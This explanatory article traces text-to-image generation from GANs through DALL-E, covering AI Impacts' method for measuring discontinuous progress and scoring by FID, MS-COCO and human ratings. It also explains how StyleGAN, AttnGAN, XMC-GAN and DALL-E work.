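# Text-to-image generation's leap from GANs to diffusion models in 2021 and 2022

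## What a break in the trend would be, and how image generators are scored

In text-to-image generation, a machine-learning model makes a new image from a written description, called a prompt. Researchers have worked on the problem since the mid-2010s, but for years the results were recognisable at best, with distorted objects and backgrounds that bled into the foreground. In 2022, three systems, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the openly released Stable Diffusion, produced images far better than anything most people had seen from a machine.

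The leap from GANs to diffusion models in 2021 and 2022 may have been a break in measured progress, or the moment when steady progress became visible. Which it was depends on what counts as a break and on how one scores an image generator. The main events follow.

- June 2014: Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN.
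- May 2016: a GAN turned written captions into images, in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016).
- February 2021: Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, described OpenAI's first DALL-E, an autoregressive model.
- May 2021: Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI reported diffusion models that beat GANs at generating images.
- December 2021: Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, applied diffusion to written prompts.
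- April 2022: OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022).
- May 2022: Google presented Imagen in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022).
- August 2022: Stable Diffusion came out with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the trained model and run it.

### Measuring a jump in years

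*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a detailed procedure for finding breaks in a trend. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. The group wanted to know how often technologies have discontinuities, which it defines as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from the earlier trend. It measures them in years, so a thirty-year discontinuity is an advance that arrived thirty years earlier than the trend predicted.

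AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the full calculation. A researcher picks a metric, collects dated records of the best value so far, and judges whether the earlier points follow a straight line or an exponential curve. The old rate is the average yearly progress between the first and last of those points. The researcher then works out how many years the new gain would have taken at the old rate, and subtracts the years that actually passed. So a metric that stays flat for a decade and then jumps exactly to where the old trend would have put it shows no discontinuity.

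Suppose, as an invented example, that an image-quality score on which higher is better rose from 20 in 2015 to 40 in 2019, or 5 points a year, and that a new model scored 110 in 2021. At the old rate, the gain of 70 points would have taken 14 years. It took 2, so the jump is 12 years. But the early scores also fit a doubling every four years. On that reading, going from 40 to 110 is about 1.46 doublings, or 5.8 years of progress, and the jump is a little under 4 years. We can't tell from the data which reading is right, because a straight line and an exponential both pass exactly through the two early points.

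AI Impacts reports a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It calls the discontinuity "moderate" if the jump is under a hundred years and "large" otherwise. The invented jump is therefore a moderate discontinuity if the earlier trend is a straight line, but not a discontinuity if the trend is exponential. A point also needs at least two earlier points to provide a trend for comparison.

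Besides measuring the size of a jump, a researcher judges whether the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, because a sparse or noisy record will produce large departures that should not be surprising. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity that passes this test "robust" and openly says that the test has no formula. The invented 12-year jump would surely fail, because it has only two early points and another curve fits them just as well.

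AI Impacts examined 38 technology trends and found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of them. Only ten events in the whole collection produced a robust jump of a century or more. The group sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these proportions are at best an upper bound for technology in general.

Two of the cases came from AI, and neither reached ten years. The rating of the best chess program showed no such jump between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence) puts the one advance in 2007 at a bit over five years. The closer parallel to 2022 is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of them, while no team in the previous two years had got below 25%. AlexNet mattered a great deal, but AI Impacts'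 *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts its jump below the threshold, at 3 years on the raw error rate, 4 years on its logarithm and 6 years on its reciprocal, all measured against a trend only two years long.

A threshold of ten years' progress is severe for a young field. The first GAN to generate images from captions dates from 2016, so that line of work was about six years old by the summer of 2022. At a steady linear rate, a ten-year jump would have had to exceed everything the field had achieved up to then. The absence of such a jump is therefore rather weak evidence that progress was smooth. Even a jump of two or three years would have been a big event for anyone working on image generation.

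Scores where lower is better also limit how large a discontinuity can appear. Suppose a score of 20 has been falling by 5 a year and cannot go below zero. On a straight line, even a perfect model is only four years' worth of progress away, so a ten-year discontinuity is impossible. This is one reason for trying logarithms and reciprocals. AI Impacts expected cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% to be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, but a straight line through raw percentages treats the two as equal. FID, the main score for image generators, also cannot go below zero.

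### Three things people mean by a break

Someone who calls 2022 a break may mean that the new models jumped above the earlier trend, that progress became permanently faster, or that the results surprised observers. Any of these can be true without the others.

AI Impacts measures the jump from the earlier trend. Evidence for a jump is a dated series of scores on one metric, all measured in the same way, with several from before the suspected jump. One model far above the trend line counts as a jump, whether progress afterwards is fast, slow or nil.

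A lasting change of slope can be confirmed only in the years that follow, and it can come without a jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the yearly rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles an hour, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it treated all the records as one linear series. In superconductors, a jump and a change of slope came together. A new material in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in operating temperature, and the yearly gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Showing a change of slope in image generation requires several models from before the arrival of diffusion and several from after. AI Impacts waits for two discontinuities in a row before assuming that progress will stay much faster.

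Benchmark scores cannot show whether people were surprised, because surprise depends on what they expected. The relevant evidence is forecasts written beforehand and a record of which images and tools the public could see and use at each date. A real jump may cause surprise, but so may research that only specialists read, a model that a company keeps private for months, or steady improvement that reaches the point where the images start to pass for photographs.

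AI Impacts also excludes metrics that go from zero to a positive number, because every new product has such a moment. The number of scooters of a given brand, for example, rises infinitely fast on the first day of production. The number of people who have made a convincing photograph by typing a sentence is such a metric. It must have risen sharply in 2022, but that reflects access to the technology and doesn't show whether the technology itself had left its trend.

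### Three kinds of generator

The systems in the list belong to three families. A GAN has two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. A trained GAN is fast because it makes an image in a single pass, but the training is delicate, and the generator may end up producing only a few kinds of image.

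An autoregressive model turns an image into a sequence of tokens and predicts them one after another, much as a language model predicts words. For DALL-E, Ramesh and colleagues compressed each image into a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and trained the model to continue a caption with the tokens of its image. Shirvani (2026) notes in *Image Generation Models* that this training is stable but generation can be slow.

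A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image is left. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that researchers have added to real images. Nichol and colleagues used 150 steps at the first, low-resolution stage for most of the sample images in their paper.

### FID

All three families produce images, so the same tests apply to them. The usual test is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues devised for judging GANs in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). FID compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, so it can't score a single image.

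The computation has three steps. One runs every image in both collections through Inception-v3, a network built to classify photographs, and keeps the list of numbers that comes out of its last pooling layer. These numbers reflect what the network has picked up about the image's content, where raw pixels would not. One then takes the mean of those lists for each collection, and the covariance, which records how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together. Finally one treats each collection as a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution and computes the distance between the two:

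FID = ||μr − μg||² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

Here μr and Σr are the mean and covariance of the real images, μg and Σg are those of the generated images, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and identical statistics give a score of zero.

The formula is easy to work out by hand when each image is described by a single number. Let the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated images mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The first term is (0 − 1)² = 1. The variances are 1 and 4, so the second term is 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1. The FID is 1 + 1 = 2. In one dimension, the second term is always the squared difference of the standard deviations.

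A generator that gets the mean exactly right but makes the same picture every time has a standard deviation of 0, so its FID is 0 + (1 − 0)² = 1. FID therefore penalises a lack of variety as well as a lack of realism.

To test FID, Heusel and colleagues took photographs of celebrities' faces and damaged them by increasing amounts, with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in pictures of other things. FID rose steadily with each kind of damage. The Inception Score, an older measure that doesn't use real images, fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. Their results also show why FIDs should be compared only on the same dataset. The same GAN design, with the same improved training, reached 12.5 on celebrity faces and 57.5 on bedrooms. Even on the same data FID has faults, and Google's Imagen team warned that it does not fully match what people perceive as quality.

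### MS-COCO, and two scores that look like one

The shared data for text-to-image models came from MS-COCO. Lin, Maire and colleagues assembled it for research on object recognition rather than image generation, and described it in *Microsoft COCO* (2014). It has 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, with labels for 91 types of object that a four-year-old would recognise. The team took pictures from Flickr, where amateurs post their photographs, and searched for pairs such as "dog + car" because a search for "dog" alone tends to return neat portraits of dogs.

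A year later, Chen, Fang and colleagues added written captions, collecting five for each training and validation image through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015). *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of image captioning, lists 82,783 images for training and 40,504 for validation.

To score a model, researchers draw 30,000 captions from the MS-COCO validation set, have the model generate an image for each, and compute the FID between those images and the validation photographs. The result is called a zero-shot FID if the model learned from other data, usually pictures and text from the internet. A trained-on-COCO FID means something different because the model has already learned from MS-COCO's training photographs and their captions.

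Training on MS-COCO makes a large difference to a model's FID. Nichol and colleagues list LAFITE, a GAN from late 2021, with an FID of 8.12 when it had trained on MS-COCO and 26.94 when it had not. The score measures likeness to MS-COCO's photographs in particular, and a model trained on them learns their typical subjects and framing as well as how to make pictures in general. A zero-shot score of 12 is therefore a much greater achievement than the same score from a model trained on MS-COCO.

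A series that starts with scores from models trained on COCO and ends with zero-shot scores makes the later models look worse than they are. Using only zero-shot scores avoids this problem, but in the tables of Nichol and colleagues and of the Imagen team, those scores start with DALL-E in 2021, and AI Impacts' method needs at least two data points before a suspected break.

"Zero-shot" is also used a little loosely. Ramesh and colleagues found that DALL-E's training data included about 21% of the MS-COCO validation images, though none of their captions. Leaving those images out of the comparison did not significantly change DALL-E's FID. Doing the same for GLIDE raised its FID from 12.24 to 12.89, but the smaller set of reference photographs could account for most of that increase.

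Inconsistent figures are a bigger worry than overlap. Nichol and colleagues list DALL-E's zero-shot FID as about 28, while the Imagen team lists it as 17.89. The difference between these two scores for the same model is about twice the gap between GLIDE's 12.24 and Imagen's 7.27. Researchers also prepare the images differently. Nichol and colleagues cropped the reference photographs to a square, whereas most earlier text-to-image work squeezed them into one.

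FID also doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. A model could score well by producing varied, COCO-like photographs that had nothing to do with their captions. To measure how well images match their prompts, called prompt fidelity, researchers use CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that scores the match between an image and a text. The survey *Text-to-image Diffusion Models in Generative AI* (2023) reports that improving the CLIP score tends to worsen FID. CLIP is also poor at counting, so its score won't reliably drop if an image shows four apples when the prompt asked for five.

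### Human ratings and Elo

Image generators can also be scored by human raters. Nichol and colleagues showed raters two images side by side and asked which looked more photorealistic or, in a separate test, which better matched the caption. If a rater said neither was clearly better, each model got half a win. They collected 1,000 comparisons for most tests. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

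Other teams designed their human evaluations differently. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI showed raters grids of images made from the same caption and also asked about diversity. The Imagen team had raters choose between its model's images and the original MS-COCO photographs, so images indistinguishable from real photographs would be chosen half the time. The team also judged MS-COCO captions too narrow to reveal differences between models, so it wrote DrawBench, 200 harder prompts that test things like counting, spatial relations, rare words and misspellings.

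A win rate describes one pair of models. To place many models on one scale, researchers convert win rates to Elo, the rating system familiar from chess, and the one in which AI Impacts measured chess programs. If one model stands d points above another, its expected win rate is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

and, turned round, d = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)). A win rate of 50% is a gap of 0 points, 75% is about 191, 90% is about 382 and 99% is about 798. The scale has two advantages for studying trends. It does not squash large differences against a ceiling of 100%, and the gaps add up. If model B stands 382 points above A, and C stands 100 above B, then C should beat A about 94% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared the two. This holds only if the raters and prompts were alike in both comparisons, and if people's preferences are consistent enough to put on a single line.

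Published win percentages need care when converted to points, because papers count votes differently. Ramesh and colleagues had five people vote on each pair of images and reported that DALL-E won the majority for realism over DF-GAN, an earlier GAN, in 90% of pairs. Treating that 90% as a win rate per vote gives DALL-E a lead of 382 points. But if each rater independently prefers DALL-E with a probability of 75%, at least three of the five will prefer it in about 90% of pairs. On that assumption, the lead is about 191 points. Nichol and colleagues counted each comparison separately, so their percentages can't be compared with DALL-E's without a correction.

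## GANs on faces and other narrow subjects, 2014 to 2020

GANs were making near-photographic portraits more than three years before DALL-E 2. They also made realistic, though less convincing, images of other subjects that a dataset could isolate, such as bedrooms and cars. Much of the realism people admired in 2022 therefore already existed in GAN images.

### How a GAN trains

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest between the generator and the discriminator as a single formula:

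min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from them. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, and E is an average over many images. Training is a minimax game in which the discriminator is adjusted to maximise V by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0, while the generator is adjusted to minimise V by making images that the discriminator scores highly.

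For any generator, the best possible discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of the image x among real and generated images. If x is three times as likely to be real as generated, D(x) should be 3/4. If the generator matches the data exactly, D is 1/2 for every image and V is 2 log(1/2), or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V a generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that it can reach it only by reproducing the data's distribution.

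The proof that GAN training converges assumes that the discriminator is optimal at every step and that the generator's distribution can be adjusted directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of the two networks in turn, using a small batch of images at a time, so the guarantee no longer holds. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), which covers GANs, accordingly treats the minimax version as mostly of theoretical interest.

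Early in training, the generated images are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. If it gives an image a 1% chance of being real, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score is only 0.01 in size, assuming the usual logistic output, so the generator learns almost nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, whose slope at the same point is 0.99.

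That change left two failures that shaped the next six years of work. The first was unstable training. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) explains that when real and generated images are too easy to tell apart, the discriminator's feedback can point in more or less random directions. The two networks can also drive each other's internal signals ever higher until training fails.

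The other failure is mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different values of z into the same few images. The generator's own objective doesn't reward variety. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by always producing whichever image scores highest. Only the discriminator pushes it towards variety, by learning to reject that image. Goodfellow and colleagues called mode collapse "the Helvetica scenario" and warned against training the generator too much between updates of the discriminator. Karras and colleagues saw collapses happen within a dozen batches.

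### From digits to megapixel portraits

The GANs of 2014 generated handwritten digits, small faces and 32-by-32-pixel pictures of objects. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their samples were better than those of existing methods. FID did not exist until 2017, so neither their paper nor the next one gives a score that we can compare with later results.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, which builds both networks from convolutional layers. These layers scan an image with small learned filters and were already standard in image recognition, but earlier attempts to scale up GANs with them had failed. Radford and colleagues found design rules that made training stable on most datasets. The most important was probably batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside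 a network and kept the generator from collapsing all its samples to a single point. They trained on about 350,000 cropped faces and on some 3 million bedrooms from LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by category. The generated bedrooms were 64 by 64 pixels.

Higher resolution makes both failures worse. More detail makes fakes easier to spot, and large images take up more memory, so each training batch has to be smaller. Karras and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia addressed this with Progressive GAN. Training starts with images of 4 by 4 pixels, and the team gradually fades in new layers until the images reach 1024 by 1024, so the networks learn the overall layout of a face first and the skin and hair later. This also made training at full size about 5.4 times as fast. The team also countered mode collapse by giving the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ.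 Progressive GAN reached an FID of 7.30 on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits that the team prepared.

StyleGAN followed a year later. In earlier generators, the random numbers entered only at the first layer. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, passed them through a small separate network and used the result to set a "style" at every layer. Styles at the coarse layers control pose and face shape, while those at the fine layers control mainly colour. Extra noise at each layer controls details such as the placement of individual hairs. The team also released FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr with more variety in age, ethnicity and background than CelebA-HQ.

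On FFHQ, StyleGAN's FID was 4.40, against 8.04 for Progressive GAN. Most of that gain came from longer training, a different loss function and better settings rather than from the styles. These changes alone brought the older design down to 5.25.

StyleGAN2 removed faults that people had learned to recognise in StyleGAN images. Most of those images contained blobs like water droplets, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, traced to a normalisation step in the generator. Replacing the step removed the droplets but improved FID only from 4.40 to 4.39. Progressive growing caused another fault, where teeth could stay aligned with the camera while the face turned. Karras and colleagues dropped progressive growing and redesigned the generator and discriminator, which took FID from 4.34 to 3.31. Larger networks brought it to 2.84.

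The last step was to train GANs on fewer images. With too few, the discriminator memorises them and its feedback becomes useless. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2020) introduced StyleGAN2-ADA, which randomly flips, rotates or recolours the images the discriminator receives, both real and generated. The generator may then learn to produce distorted images. If every image gets a random quarter-turn, the discriminator cannot tell which way up a face should be. If some images are left unrotated, upright faces remain the most common, and the generator can learn the right orientation. The system raises the probability of distortion when the discriminator becomes too confident about its training images, and lowers it again afterwards.

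StyleGAN2-ADA cut FID from 57.26 to 18.22 when training from scratch on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from the collection of the Metropolitan Museum of Art. It brought no comparable improvement on large datasets. In tests on the full FFHQ dataset, doubled in size with mirrored copies, distorting images at a fixed rate made the results worse. StyleGAN2-ADA therefore made GANs practical for more subjects but did not improve the best faces.

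The table gives the FIDs that can be compared between models. The face images are 1024 by 1024 pixels, the cars 512 by 384 and the cats 256 by 256.

| Model | Date | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ | LSUN cars | LSUN cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | 7.30 | 8.04 (StyleGAN team's re-run) | – | – |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | 5.17 | 4.40 | 3.27 | 8.53 |
| StyleGAN2 | December 2019 | – | 2.84 | 2.32 | 6.93 |

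StyleGAN2-ADA is missing because its FFHQ tests used images of 256 by 256 pixels.

FFHQ is the only dataset with scores for three successive models, and progress on it looks smooth. FID fell about 40% a year between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, and 35% in the following year. StyleGAN2's gain took twelve months. It would have taken about ten if FID had kept falling by the same percentage each year, and six if it had kept falling by the same number of points, so neither projection shows a jump. But these are only three results from one laboratory, and small differences between them mean little. When the StyleGAN team re-ran Progressive GAN on CelebA-HQ, it got an FID of 7.79, compared with 7.30 in the original paper.

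### How often people took the faces for photographs

*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test, built at Stanford, of whether people believe an image is real, which FID doesn't measure. Thirty Mechanical Turk raters judged each model. Each rater saw 100 images one at a time, with no time limit, and knew that half were real photographs and half generated. To qualify, raters had to correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the fakes in a trial round. They earned two cents for each right answer. The HYPE score is the share of all images that raters misjudged, so random guessing would give a score of about 50%.

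Raters took 28.4% of StyleGAN's full-size FFHQ faces for photographs and 26.8% of the real photographs for fakes, which gives a HYPE score of 27.6%. StyleGAN generated these faces with truncation, a setting that keeps the random styles close to the average face, improving quality but reducing variety. Without truncation, raters took only 18.5% of the fakes for photographs. FID, where lower is better, was worse with truncation (13.8) than without it (4.4), because it also penalises the loss of variety.

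Paid raters still caught about seven in ten of the best generated faces of 2018, so the faces were well short of indistinguishable from real ones. But these raters had passed a screening test, knew that half the images were fake and could look for as long as they liked. Someone scrolling past a profile picture without these advantages would surely catch fewer. In a timed version of the test, raters needed to see a face for about 0.36 seconds to tell reliably whether it was real. The figures also predate StyleGAN2, which removed the droplet-shaped artifacts.

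Small images were much more convincing. At 64 by 64 pixels, people judged 62.2% of StyleGAN's faces to be real, about the same as for real photographs (60.7%).

The small faces also allow a comparison with older models, and progress on them looks less smooth than on FFHQ. Raters accepted 1.7% of the faces from WGAN-GP and 6.2% of those from BEGAN, two GANs from the spring of 2017. They accepted 46.2% of those from Progressive GAN, which came out that October. The FFHQ series begins with Progressive GAN, so it may well start just after the fastest improvement. We can't express that improvement as years of progress, because the two earlier models came out within weeks of each other and don't establish a trend.

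### Why the realism stayed with faces

Generated images of objects fooled people much less often. Zhou and colleagues also tested BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet's many categories. Its HYPE score reached 23% for libraries but only about 2% for baseball players. A picture of a baseball player usually includes a face, but the face is small, can be anywhere in the frame and is part of a moving body.

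Portrait datasets remove these difficulties. The photographs behind CelebA-HQ ranged from 43 by 55 pixels to several thousand on a side, and some showed crowds. For Progressive GAN, Karras and colleagues used the positions of the eyes and mouth to rotate and crop each picture, then kept the best 30,000 of 202,599. FFHQ's portraits are also aligned and cropped. The eyes are in nearly the same place in every training image, so the network has little variation in face position or size to learn. LSUN's cat pictures had no such preparation, and the StyleGAN team called them a difficult dataset because of their variation in pose, zoom and background.

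Each network also learned only one kind of subject. To cover LSUN's 30 categories, the Progressive GAN team trained 30 separate networks. A network trained on bedrooms can't generate a cat, let alone a cat on a bed, which also requires learning how cats and beds appear together. StyleGAN2-ADA reduced the number of pictures needed for a new subject to a few thousand, but someone still had to collect them and train a network on them.

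Users could not describe the image they wanted to these models in words. The input was a list of random numbers with no documented meaning. StyleGAN let a user copy the pose of one generated face and the colouring of another, but the StyleGAN2-ADA paper says that its method offers no direct control over identity, pose or expression. GANs that took captions had existed since *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis*, but they were a separate line of work and produced much less convincing pictures.

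GANs had come close to photographic realism in narrow domains before 2021. The advance in 2022 was that one model could draw almost any subject or combination of subjects from a written prompt. Even a smooth series of face scores can't show whether this was a break in the trend. That requires scores for models that had to draw varied scenes from captions.

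## Generating images from captions before diffusion, 2016 to 2021

Between 2016 and early 2021, most systems that generated images from captions were GANs. Researchers usually trained them on fewer than 100,000 captioned photographs and improved them by finding better ways to feed the caption into the network. OpenAI's DALL-E used a simpler design, a much larger network and far more training data. Human raters greatly preferred its images to those of a recent GAN, but its FID was no better. OpenAI also released CLIP, the model it used to select DALL-E's best images. Hobbyists soon used CLIP to make pictures of almost anything they could describe, although few looked real.

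### The first GAN that took captions

Many different pictures fit the same caption. For example, "this small bird has a short, pointy orange beak and white belly" doesn't specify the pose or the background, so a network has no single correct image to copy. Scott Reed and colleagues argued in *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* that GANs suit this problem because a discriminator can accept any plausible picture.

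Their system uses a text encoder to turn the caption into 1,024 numbers. The team trained the encoder beforehand to give similar numbers to captions and photographs of the same kind of bird or flower. The generator compresses the caption's 1,024 numbers to 128, appends them to its usual random input and produces an image of 64 by 64 pixels. The discriminator also receives the caption.

At first, a discriminator can reject the poor generated images without using the caption at all. Reed and colleagues therefore added real photographs with the wrong captions, which the discriminator must also reject. Let s_r be its score for a real photograph with the right caption, s_w for a real photograph with a wrong one, and s_f for a generated image. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

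log(s_r) + (log(1 − s_w) + log(1 − s_f)) / 2

so the generator has to match the caption as well as look realistic. StackGAN and DF-GAN later kept this method.

The team had only five captions for each of 11,788 bird photographs and 8,189 flower photographs, so they also trained the generator on averages of two captions' encodings, which required no new captions. The bird images were reliably plausible only with this addition. Flowers were easier, and the team guessed that this was because birds' bodies are more alike across species, which makes a badly formed bird easier to spot.

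On MS-COCO's everyday scenes, the same design produced sharp pictures that looked encouraging from a distance. Up close, the scenes usually made no sense, and the people in baseball pictures were blobs without clear limbs.

### Better ways to use the caption

In *StackGAN*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2016) added layers to the 2016 design to reach 256 by 256 pixels, but the images were nonsensical. They then split the job between two GANs. The first makes a 64-by-64 sketch with rough shapes and colours. The second uses the sketch and the caption to produce the full-size image, correcting mistakes and adding details such as beaks and eyes.

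StackGAN also varies the caption's encoding slightly by drawing it at random from a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the caption. This fills some of the gaps between the few captions in the training data. Without it, a version that generated full-size images in a single stage produced the same image for a given caption regardless of the random input.

Ten people ranked StackGAN's MS-COCO images against those of the 2016 GAN. StackGAN's average rank was 1.11 and the older model's was 1.89, so StackGAN came first about 89% of the time. But when the first-stage sketch had no plausible shape, the second stage usually couldn't fix it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their MS-COCO images were worse than their images of birds and flowers. In *StackGAN++* (2017), the same team described a multi-stage successor that trained more stably.

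Both StackGAN and the 2016 GAN represented the whole caption as one list of numbers, which obscures what each word contributes. *AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) kept a separate list for every word. Its network still starts with a small image based on the whole sentence, then enlarges it twice. At each enlargement, it computes how relevant each word is to each region of the image and gives the region an average of the words' lists, weighted by relevance. A region that will become a wing can draw mostly on "red", while the background draws on other words.

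AttnGAN also has a separate matching model, trained on real photographs to pick the right caption from a batch of 50. The generator was then trained to make images that the matching model pairs with their captions. In a smaller version of AttnGAN trained on birds, with the weight of this objective set to 0.1, the matching model ranked an image's own caption first among 100 candidates for 17% of images. Raising the weight to 5 increased that share to 59%, but this overstates the gain because the generator was trained against the same model that did the ranking.

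AttnGAN could handle captions for scenes that don't exist, such as a stop sign floating on a lake. It could also produce birds that were sharp and detailed but had several heads, because matching words to image regions improves the parts of an image without ensuring that they fit together.

*DM-GAN* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2019) addressed the final image's dependence on the first small image. It stores the caption's words in a memory and retrieves the most relevant ones for each region of the rough image. One learned gate sets how strongly each word enters the memory, given what the rough image already contains, and another sets how much of the retrieved information goes into the new image. FID fell from AttnGAN's 23.98 to 16.09 on birds, but by only 8% on MS-COCO.

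Tao, Tang and colleagues (2020) argued in *DF-GAN* that stacked generators produce images that look like fuzzy shapes with details pasted on. They instead used a single generator that works up to 256 by 256 pixels and brings in the caption at every size. At each step, small networks compute a scale γ and a shift θ from the sentence for every channel x of the image's internal representation, and the generator replaces x with γx + θ. This takes much less computation than comparing every word with every region.

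Tao and colleagues also changed how the discriminator judges whether images match their captions. They penalised it when its score changed sharply around real photographs with matching captions, so that the generator could converge towards such images more easily. In a test on bird images, ten people rated the match between image and caption from 1 to 5. The penalty raised the average rating from 1.46 to 3.55. The average reached 4.61 when the discriminator also gave a single score for realism and caption match, instead of the separate scores used in earlier designs.

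### Contrastive losses and XMC-GAN

In January 2021, Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, presented Google's XMC-GAN, another GAN with a single generator. Its main addition was a set of contrastive losses, which train a network to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. For image i in a batch, the loss is

−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) )

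where s_ij is the similarity between image i and caption j. Suppose a batch has three captions, and an image scores 3 with its own and 0 with each of the others. The probability of the right caption is e³ / (e³ + 2), or about 91%, and the loss is 0.09. If all three scores were equal, the probability would be 33% and the loss 1.10. The network can therefore reduce the loss by raising the similarity of true pairs or lowering that of false ones.

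AttnGAN's matching model had used a similar loss, but XMC-GAN applied it more widely, matching whole images to sentences, regions to words, and each generated image to the real photograph with the same caption. The discriminator did much of this matching itself and kept learning from real photographs during training.

The team tested these losses separately and in combination on MS-COCO, using a smaller version of the model. With none of them, FID was 39.28. The sentence loss alone lowered it to 19.25, the sentence and word losses together to 14.25, and the best combination with image-to-image losses to 11.12. The full model reached 9.33, compared with 24.70 for the best earlier model in the comparison.

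Human raters preferred XMC-GAN's images to those of three earlier GANs by a wide margin. For each of 1,000 captions, five raters ranked the four models' images for realism and for how well they matched the caption. XMC-GAN came first in 77.3% of the rankings for realism and 74.1% for caption match. The runner-up came first in fewer than 10% for either.

The same comparison shows that the Inception Score, the main measure in the StackGAN and AttnGAN papers, was a poor guide to image quality on MS-COCO. CP-GAN, one of the losing models, scored 52.73, far above the 34.88 of real photographs, while XMC-GAN scored only 30.45. AttnGAN had raised the best score on MS-COCO from 9.58 to 25.89, but that increase is therefore weak evidence of how much its images improved.

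XMC-GAN was still a specialized model, and its MS-COCO version was trained on only about 82,000 photographs. The team also trained a version on a more varied collection of 507,000 photographs with long spoken descriptions, but its FID on that collection was 26.91. GANs were improving quickly on MS-COCO, but nobody had yet shown whether the same designs would work on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web.

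### How DALL-E turns a caption into an image

OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 and published the paper in February. Ramesh and colleagues asked whether small datasets and models, rather than poor designs, were limiting the field. They collected 250 million image-text pairs from the internet, roughly 3,000 times as many images as in MS-COCO's training set, and trained a model in two stages.

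In the first stage, a discrete autoencoder compresses the image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 196,608 numbers, which is far too many to predict one by one. The autoencoder's encoder turns the picture into tokens, and its decoder turns the tokens back into a picture. Training adjusts both together so that the decoded picture resembles the original.

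Choosing one token out of 8,192 leaves no intermediate options, so training can't measure how a slightly different choice would have improved the picture. The team therefore started with weighted mixtures of tokens and sharpened them during training until each was almost a single token. The compression loses fine detail. A cat is still recognizable in the reconstructed picture, but the texture of its fur and the writing on a shopfront may be lost or distorted.

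In the second stage, a transformer learns to predict tokens. Transformers are the networks behind modern language models, and DALL-E's has 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each training example is one sequence of up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. The transformer learns the probability of every token given all the earlier ones:

p(text, image) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × …

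The team gave the image tokens seven-eighths of the weight in training and the text one-eighth.

To generate a picture, the user supplies only the text. The transformer computes a probability for each of the 8,192 possible first image tokens, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process until it has all 1,024 image tokens. The decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. Because the picks are random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

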